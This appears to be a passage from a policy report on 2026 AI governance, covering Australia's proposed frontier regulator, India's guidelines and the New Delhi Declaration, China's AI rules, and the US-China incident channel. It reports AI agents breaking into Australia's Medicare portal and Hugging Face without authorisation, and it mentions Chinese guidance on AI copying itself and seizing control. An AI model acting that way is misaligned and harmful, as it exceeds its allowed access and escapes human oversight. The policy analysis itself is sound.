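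On 10 November the Australian government announced a frontier AI regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. There is no draft law yet, but companies would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, let outsiders evaluate their models and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

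### Whether companies cooperate without a duty

Supporters of light rules can point out that OpenAI reported the breach itself. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might have gone undiscovered if his company had not sent its email. A company that expected prosecution might have searched its old records less carefully, or consulted its lawyers before writing anything down.

But OpenAI chose when to report, whom to tell and how much to say, and by its own account it chose badly. Neither of Kwon's explanations for the delay involved fear of regulators. He also told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting because it would set "clear expectations", which makes it hard to argue that a reporting duty would make companies stay silent.

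Under the five-day limit in Europe's Code of Practice, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard about 24 days sooner, but the breach would still have gone unreported for nearly two months because OpenAI did not know about it. Closer monitoring might have caught it, and OpenAI has improved its monitoring without a new law. It now watches training runs in real time, Kwon said, and it told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. That is a good result for voluntary action, though it followed a public scandal, and OpenAI could drop the practice if it became inconvenient.

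The evidence that light laws adapt faster also looks mixed. Albanese changed policy twice in 2026, and OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks, but binding rules will not reach parliament until 2027. A government that already had a statute could have amended it. South Korea has one, but its ministry would probably have struggled with a similar breach, because it is deferring most investigations, the breach killed nobody, and the Act leaves liability for agents unclear.

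The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that Australia's announcement does not limit how officials could use what a company discloses in an incident report, although the review recommends exploring protections for those who report. Without such limits, the proposed crime could give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A sensible law would punish late reporting severely and treat prompt reports leniently. The government also needs staff who can read the reports, and Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, responded to the plan by asking where those people are.

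The proposal is stronger than European law in one respect. It would require security controls at every stage of development, including internal runs like the one in June, which the AI Act may exempt as research and testing. But it would apply only to frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia". An agent run by a company with no Australian business could reach the same Medicare portal over the internet, and the new regulator would have little power over its developer.

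## Access and development as the priority of India and other developing countries

India's government has worried more about getting too little access to AI than about dangers such as break-ins by AI agents. Many governments in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, share this concern. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of some of them in New York in September 2026 and said that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

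### The case for access

Supporters of this position hold that exclusion from AI is itself a harm. A rural clinic that can't afford software for reading X-rays will miss some cases of tuberculosis, and nobody will record these misses as AI incidents because no AI was involved. A few countries and companies control most of the computing power and the best models, so everyone else gets access on their terms. If they also write the safety rules, they can use them to protect their lead. India wants to make sure that AI is "not concentrated in a handful of firms or geographies", according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau.

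India's own situation supports the claim about concentration. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) describes India's heavy reliance on foreign models, imported chips and American cloud services. In November 2026 the government presented three models by Indian companies, but ZenteiQ had trained its two on Google's chips.

The claim that safety rules protect the leaders is weaker, at least for rules that apply only above a computing threshold. EKA-1, the largest of the three Indian models, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly an eighth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so EKA-1's developer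 would not face the heaviest duties in either place.

The American directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a much better example for India's case, because US officials wrote it to protect American security and Indian users also lost access.

### Frontier risks in countries without frontier models

Frontier AI can harm countries that have never built it. An AI agent that breaks into computers over the internet can reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Paris, and the Nairobi hospital may have fewer people to repair the damage.

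On 21 September, officials at India's IT ministry said India had no reason to stop its AI research because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Researchers at leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe at the time, and some people wanted a pause. India mostly wants applications and models that work for its own people. The officials added that companies already have to report cyber incidents, including those caused by AI agents, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for these reports.

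This is a good reason for India not to pause. Stopping work on applications such as a Hindi app for farmers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But continuing that work does not protect India from other countries' models. A duty to report incidents also helps only if somebody notices them, and Australia's Medicare agency learned of its own breach from OpenAI.

Access can also be part of the protection, because a bank in Mumbai has the same reason to want Mythos for cyberdefence as the governments at Évian had. The Indian officials did not make this argument, though it answers the objection better than the one they made.

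Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, gave another reply on 7 October, saying that the United States and China should not settle safety rules by themselves, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). He also cited Mythos and the Hugging Face attack as evidence of a dire need for guardrails. If every country bears the risk, each has a fair claim to be consulted, but Shrivastava did not say which rules India would support.

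Kirti Vardhan Singh, an Indian junior foreign minister, asked for meaningful human oversight at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July and called the UN the right place to build agreement, according to NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue*. He also said that developing countries could not take a real part in decisions on AI governance until they closed gaps in expertise and resources.

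### India's governance guidelines

A committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote India's AI governance guidelines, which the government launched on 5 November 2025. The guidelines are based on seven principles, or "sutras": trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

The committee qualified its slogan "Innovation over restraint", which resembles Vance's message in Paris. It wrote that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read literally, this applies only when the benefits and risks look evenly matched, but in practice it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to hold a product back. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, called "Do No Harm" the core principle (Press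 Information Bureau, 2025), which would put the burden on the developer. The two slogans therefore conflict when nobody has yet measured a product's dangers.

The committee thought that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime could deal with many AI risks. It also admitted that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that it was unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. Its plan called first for new institutions and an Indian method of classifying risks, then for a national database of AI incidents and amendments to existing laws, and finally for new laws on emerging risks.

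The committee listed loss of control as a risk and recommended compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. This requirement would help if a bank or power company gave an AI system too much freedom, but it would not cover a foreign developer's internal tests.

In April 2026 the Indian government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, under the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to coordinate policy across ministries. The group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. The choice will depend on whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust. Officials could therefore defer a reliable system because it would put too many people out of work, whereas an American or British security institute would not consider weighing job losses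 part of its job. The group will also study emerging risks, but officials wanted it to steer money to selected uses in areas such as health care and farming, with results in 12 to 18 months, as Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports.

### A safety institute still to open

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, it would have a hub in the government and partners in universities and companies, and its research would use Indian data and suit the country's languages and cultures. Under IndiaAI's call for partners, each partner would run its own "cell" and do the technical work the institute assigned to it.

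The ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026. In October, 21 months after the announcement, Shrivastava said the institute was still to be formally constituted. He pointed to 13 projects already under way on safe and trusted AI. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

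In Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, an Indian policy initiative, connects this delay with the access argument. He writes that no Indian body exists solely to test the models that companies release to Indian users, so officials can't say whether a model works safely in Indian languages. India has a voice in most of the forums that are writing standards, but "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He is right that this lack of evidence weakens India's complaint about rules made by others. India, not the United States or China, is responsible for the vacant director's post in New Delhi.

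India has moved much faster on computing power. The IndiaAI Mission sets aside about 44% of its 103.7 billion rupee budget for computing, and by June 2026 it had lined up more than 45,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers and companies can use them at subsidised prices, and 237 projects had done so by August. In the earlier European example, 10,000 chips were enough to train a model well above the EU's threshold in five months. India might therefore be able to train a much larger model than EKA-1 if it could give one team enough good chips in one place. Sharing the chips among hundreds of projects is consistent with the officials' claim that they care more about useful applications than reaching the frontier.

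### From voluntary norms to a draft law

On 8 October, less than three weeks after his officials had seen no reason to slow down, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on a new AI law within a month. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* calls this a shift, because the government had previously argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. The 2025 committee had left new laws until last less than a year earlier.

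In November, officials were still arguing over its form. One told the newspaper that if the ministry "gets tight, it affects everyone", so he preferred to let the regulators of banking and other critical sectors set stricter rules. On 30 October, the telecoms regulator had proposed that phone companies report serious AI failures and take responsibility for AI they buy from vendors. Sector regulators know their industries, but none supervises a company that develops frontier models.

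The draft law may fill that gap. According to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. It expected to publish its paper in December at the earliest and might introduce a bill in the next Budget Session of parliament. The same sources said the draft was in its final stages, which is late to start consulting.

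If India required models to pass a test before launch, it would go further than the EU, where developers don't need permission to release a model. India would also have to open its institute, which it has not yet done. A developer that found the test slow or expensive might release its new models in India late or not at all, which would reduce some of the access the government has campaigned for.

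### The New Delhi Declaration

India put access at the centre of the New Delhi Declaration, the international text produced by the AI Impact Summit of 16 to 21 February 2026. Like the Paris statement, the declaration is non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, describes the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. That is roughly right, though the Bletchley governments also wrote about jobs, health and justice.

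The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras". Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

| Theme | Initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other countries |
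| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

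The charter on access is closest to India's argument, but the signatories only "take note" of it, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without endorsing it. The result is weak by the standard of the access argument itself, because the signatories recognise that poorer countries need affordable AI but do not promise them chips or money. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text.

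The signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. India's guidelines, published three months earlier, are much more explicit, naming both cyberattacks and loss of control. The Trusted AI Commons is probably the most useful item here, because a country that can't afford a safety institute could at least use another country's tests.

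### How many endorsed it

Reports give different but consistent totals for endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) gives 88 countries at adoption, counting the EU as a country. The 88 were 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the same list without IFAD.

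The ministry's own list is now one longer. It names 90 countries and the two organisations, so 92 parties is the best figure.

Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are all on the New Delhi list. Governments at war or close to it don't usually agree on anything that would require much of them. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, only Türkiye is also missing from the New Delhi one. Nigeria, which helped to found the Paris summit's platform for public interest AI, and South Africa are not on the New Delhi list either, so the declaration can't be treated as the position of the whole developing world.

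### What the companies promised

Leading AI companies separately endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at the summit. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and local contexts. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as participants alongside global developers.

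Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these promises safety commitments. The label only loosely fits the promise on usage, which is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. It fits the promise on languages better. If a model refuses to help with a poison in English but not in Tamil, testing only in English will miss the problem, and a medical chatbot that misunderstands Bengali can injure someone even if nobody misuses it. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment to multilingual testing the first of its kind and the product of years of research and advocacy, but notes that it isn't binding.

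In New Delhi, companies promised to learn more about their models. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Seoul promise is harder to keep, and the New Delhi promise does not replace it.

### Why the United States and Britain signed

The New Delhi text omits nearly everything the American government reportedly disliked in the Paris statement a year earlier. The Paris signatories wrote of inclusive and sustainable AI, gender equality, linguistic diversity and the integrity of information, and reaffirmed the UN's plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel. None of these phrases or plans appears in the New Delhi text. It still covers energy, but as a matter of efficiency and affordability. The New Delhi signatories also promise to respect national sovereignty,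 and they mention other international initiatives without naming the UN, which India's minister praised in Geneva five months later.

India's main goal of spreading AI to more countries also suited the United States, which had sent Michael Kratsios to New Delhi to promote American AI exports. The United States could therefore sign a text about access and reject global governance of AI at the same summit without contradicting itself. India also joined Pax Silica at the summit, a sign, according to Fortune, that relations had become much warmer after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

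Every major power could accept the declaration, including the United States, which had rejected the previous one. A critic would say it must therefore have been written to avoid troubling the AI industry, and that seems a fair description of the security passage. But the hosts may have thought a weak text with American support was worth more to developing countries than a stronger one without it, since most of the chips and models those countries need come from American companies. India's approach resembles the "managed interdependence" that Brookings recommends.

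Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025 its government refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The New Delhi text has no plan for global governance, and its signatories say only that understanding "potential security aspects remains important". Even if a text with no governance plan can't be unclear about governance, the security objection still applies, so a government that refused the Paris text for those reasons should have refused this one too. The signature therefore makes it seem more likely that the American refusal influenced the British one in Paris, though ministers may simply have decided that a second refusal was not worth annoying India.

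### Brazil, Kenya and the Gulf

Brazil signed the summit texts in both Paris and New Delhi. The Paris text favoured international governance and the New Delhi text avoided it, so the signatures show that Brazil likes to take part but don't show which approach it prefers.

Kenya also signed both, and has worked more closely with European governments on protecting children than India has. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, it launched a children's rights coalition with France, Spain and Australia, which 26 countries supported, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children*. Kenya was also one of the nine founders of the public interest AI platform, so its government has pursued both access and protection through joint projects with richer countries.

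The United Arab Emirates also wants access, but unlike India, which asks for affordable resources and a say in decisions, it can offer capital in return for both. An Emirati fund is financing a data centre in France, one of the country's research institutes signed the Seoul commitments as a developer, and its government signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined dozens of countries, including Egypt and South Africa, in a declaration on children and AI promoted by France. President Macron said they had agreed that no AI system should reach children without first being tested, assessed and authorised. This is far stricter than anything in the New Delhi text, though UA.News reports that the signatories aim for concrete results by 2045.

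Bahrain went further on frontier AI. Its leader was one of six heads of state or government who signed the 2026 Paris Call when France launched it on 9 November, with those of Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). India was not among these first signatories, although its ministry was then drafting a law that might also cover frontier models.

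## China's idea of AI safety and its talks with the United States

China's government makes much the same case for access to AI as India's does. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping warned against "new historical injustices" in the AI era (Ma, 2026). But China also has companies close to the frontier and has had binding rules on chatbots since 2023. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

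### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries should guard together against the *anquan* risks of AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates this as "safety risks", while Rediff (2026), an Indian news site that cites the same state news agency, has "security risks". Both translations are correct, but an American official might take the first to mean faulty models and the second to mean hackers and spies. Because *anquan* covers both meanings, Xi did not have to choose between them, and Britain's decision to turn its AI Safety Institute into an AI Security Institute is hard to express in Chinese.

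Chinese officials use the word "safety" for forbidden political content, social unrest, leaks of personal data, attacks on networks and, more recently, AI that escapes human control. China's binding rules give a better idea of which of these dangers matter most to them.

### What Chinese companies must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six other government bodies. The measures took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from producing material that incites subversion or harms national unity or social stability. They must also prevent discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and protect personal information. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security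 assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm.

In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set a test for the duties on content. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics or history.

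Because these checks come before launch, China is stricter on this point than the EU. But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that ran an internal test like the one OpenAI ran in July 2026 would fall outside these rules, although laws against computer crime might still apply. Lawyers see a similar gap in the EU's AI Act.

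Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Users can see or hear one label, and another in the file's metadata identifies the provider. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users about suspected AI content. The labels help people spot a fake video of a relative asking for money, and help the authorities trace a political video to the service that made it.

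China's rules on human-like interaction services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulator's draft of December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, decided to disable custom humanlike agents before the rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026). They evidently expected the regulator to enforce the rules.

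### Loss of control

Frontier risks appear mainly in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the same standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version already covered the possibility of an AI system acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to take control from people. The committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles in the second version, which also covered the use of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

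China had therefore named loss of control as a danger well before the attack on Hugging Face, and before Lutnick left it off his list for CAISI. It may have done so partly because its government worries about stability and treats any large disorder as a security problem, whether or not there is a culprit.

But the framework is guidance with no penalties, whereas the regulator can suspend a chatbot over its answers. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no detailed duties for frontier developers. Chinese officials worry about both kinds of danger, but they have given the rules on content much more legal force.

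### What China offers other countries

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own plan, which aimed for technological dominance. The Chinese plan proposes shared infrastructure, cooperation on open-source AI, help for developing countries and joint work on risks, with a central role for the UN.

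At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the proposal that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. Neither man suggested that it inspect models or stop their release. The organization could give poorer countries more say over standards than they have in American-led groups such as Pax Silica, though a headquarters in Shanghai would also give China influence over its agenda.

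Chinese diplomats describe access to AI as a right. At the UN in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for sovereign equality and for "ensuring the rights of all countries to develop AI", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). If every country has that right, American controls on chips look like a violation of it, so the principle would help China as well as Kenya.

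The most useful part of the offer comes from Chinese companies, many of which publish their models' weights. *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, reports that their capable, low-priced models are spreading abroad. A hospital that has downloaded one can't lose access to it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did, but the model may refuse political questions, as Chinese rules require, unless someone retrains it.

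Washington accuses Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models, while Beijing calls the technique standard industry practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in November, claiming that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). His claim is false, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal came from OpenAI.

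### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing frontier AI development, with cooperation between the United States and China. China's leaders and state-backed media called his warnings fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump thought China would gain the advantage instead, and called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy". China did not join that month's appeal for international oversight.

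A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, but if everyone slowed while American chip controls stayed in place, China would find it harder to close the gap. Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion by also writing that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. So a Chinese official could believe everything in the framework about loss of control and still reject his plan.

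### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. The talks stalled, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites that failure as a reason to pair senior officials with technical experts.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

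Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, and Bessent said the talks would be called "the U.S.-China AI Dialogue".

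At the White House on 24 September, Xi named AI first among the subjects to discuss and said it must remain "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

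### What they wrote down in September

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The passages on AI are almost identical. Both governments recorded a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a bilateral channel for incidents. They differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

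The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the wording the United States had chosen, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. The name matters little in itself, but China's continued use of "AI" in its own text is a reason for caution about other agreements that only the American side has announced.

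The White House did not explain what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. In a separate arrangement, China's foreign ministry announced plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

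American officials soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

### What Bessent said in November

On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue than either government had announced in September. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could let American and Chinese testers learn from each other without either country accepting the other's rules.

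Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi again asked for AI to remain under human control, and China's account of the meeting said the two countries would cooperate more on AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from that interview: that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

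The first commitment would require a person to take part whenever a drone selected a target or an air defence system fired at a missile, while the second would let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave the rest to machines. The American government has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

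VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but it is stronger evidence of what China accepts because China put it in writing.

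Both armed forces also have reasons to reduce the human role. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He welcomed the understanding but warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

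Trump's remarks went beyond military matters. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. His tone had changed since September, when he said he wanted to leave AI as it was. But he did not describe any guardrails or regulations, and China's published accounts contain no joint regulations.

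### Whether the incident channel works

On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. There has been no public sign since then that either government has staffed it, set a threshold for using it or sent a warning through it. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November or counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange.

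For a channel to work, each government would first need to learn about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, agree on a threshold and probably appoint technical staff. US federal law does not require frontier developers to report such incidents, though companies in California report to the state. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. This rule would help more if an incident harmed a Chinese network than if a Chinese developer lost track of its AI agents.

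Experts also disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold, but it would not meet Chan's because Australian officials rated its impact as low. A high threshold would prevent many warnings about minor events but could also exclude the early signs of a larger problem.

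If the OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese health portal on 19 June instead, and Chinese engineers had noticed the same day, they would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. American officials could not have explained it, because OpenAI did not write up the breach until 12 August. But China could have used the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate, and the United States could have asked the company to look into it. Such questions may be the channel's best use in its early years. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, one purpose of the proposal was to stop either country from mistaking an autonomous system's action for an attack, which could set off a rapid exchange between automated weapons.

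### Shared safety or relief from export controls

One interpretation of China's conduct is that it wants shared safety rules because it fears AI. Xi raised human control in Washington and Shenzhen, and a US official told the Los Angeles Times that his remarks in September reflected growing concern within China. Chinese regulators had warned about loss of control before there was much diplomatic advantage in doing so. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has also held 13 rounds of an unofficial dialogue with American experts. In the latest round, participants worked through scenarios involving non-state groups and inconsistent AI behaviour, and discussed AI and nuclear weapons, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

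On another reading, China uses safety talks to gain influence and protect its access to chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Two days later Xi greeted Trump at the airport, breaking with nearly five decades of precedent. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Global Times reported Xi's request for cooperation on AI safety alongside an expert's demand that Washington deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

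Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to develop their own. The low orders might suggest that relief from export controls is not Beijing's main aim. But Beijing could refuse to depend on second-tier American chips and still want to keep renting better ones abroad, which the November rule restricts.

China also did not make the September agreement conditional on chips, at least in public. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping export controls out of the dialogue, and neither government's text on the dialogue mentions them. Three days after the new chip rule, Xi asked for more cooperation on AI. In contrast, China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi's response to the chip rule supports the safety reading only weakly, because he had other reasons to keep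 Trump friendly.

The two motives are compatible, and China probably has both. It has good reason to fear an AI accident that another nuclear power mistakes for an attack, and an incident channel would reduce that danger without slowing Chinese companies. Its conduct gives much less reason to think it wants international rules that would bind its own developers. It rejected a slowdown, it asks for an equal right to develop AI, and its guidance on loss of control is voluntary. The channel could provide better evidence, because a government that used it to report a serious accident at one of its own companies would be giving a rival embarrassing information for the sake of safety.

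## The dispute over international oversight

The US government opposes "global governance" of AI but has agreed to discuss AI risks with China. It can do both because people use "global governance" to mean very different arrangements, from a panel of scientists to an agency that could stop a model's release. At the UN in September 2026, supporters and opponents often had different arrangements in mind.

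### Four meanings of global governance

The mildest form of international oversight is shared scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries review the evidence together and each government decides how to respond. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both work this way. Secretary-General António Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body for one year in 2023, and the General Assembly created the panel in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*. The panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and loss of human control, on 21 September 2026 (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). Guterres then encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. The panel needs their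 help because much of the best evidence about dangerous AI behaviour is in the companies' own records.

At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister asked for meaningful human oversight. The Dialogue gives small countries a hearing they don't get in talks between Washington and Beijing. But it had little visible influence on the argument that followed. The governments that called for oversight in September referred to "existing international mechanisms" without naming the Dialogue.

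Common standards are more demanding. They require governments or experts to agree, for example, on how to test a model, how to isolate it during the test, and which incidents a company should report. Companies can follow these standards voluntarily, as with the Hiroshima code of conduct, or governments can write them into their own laws.

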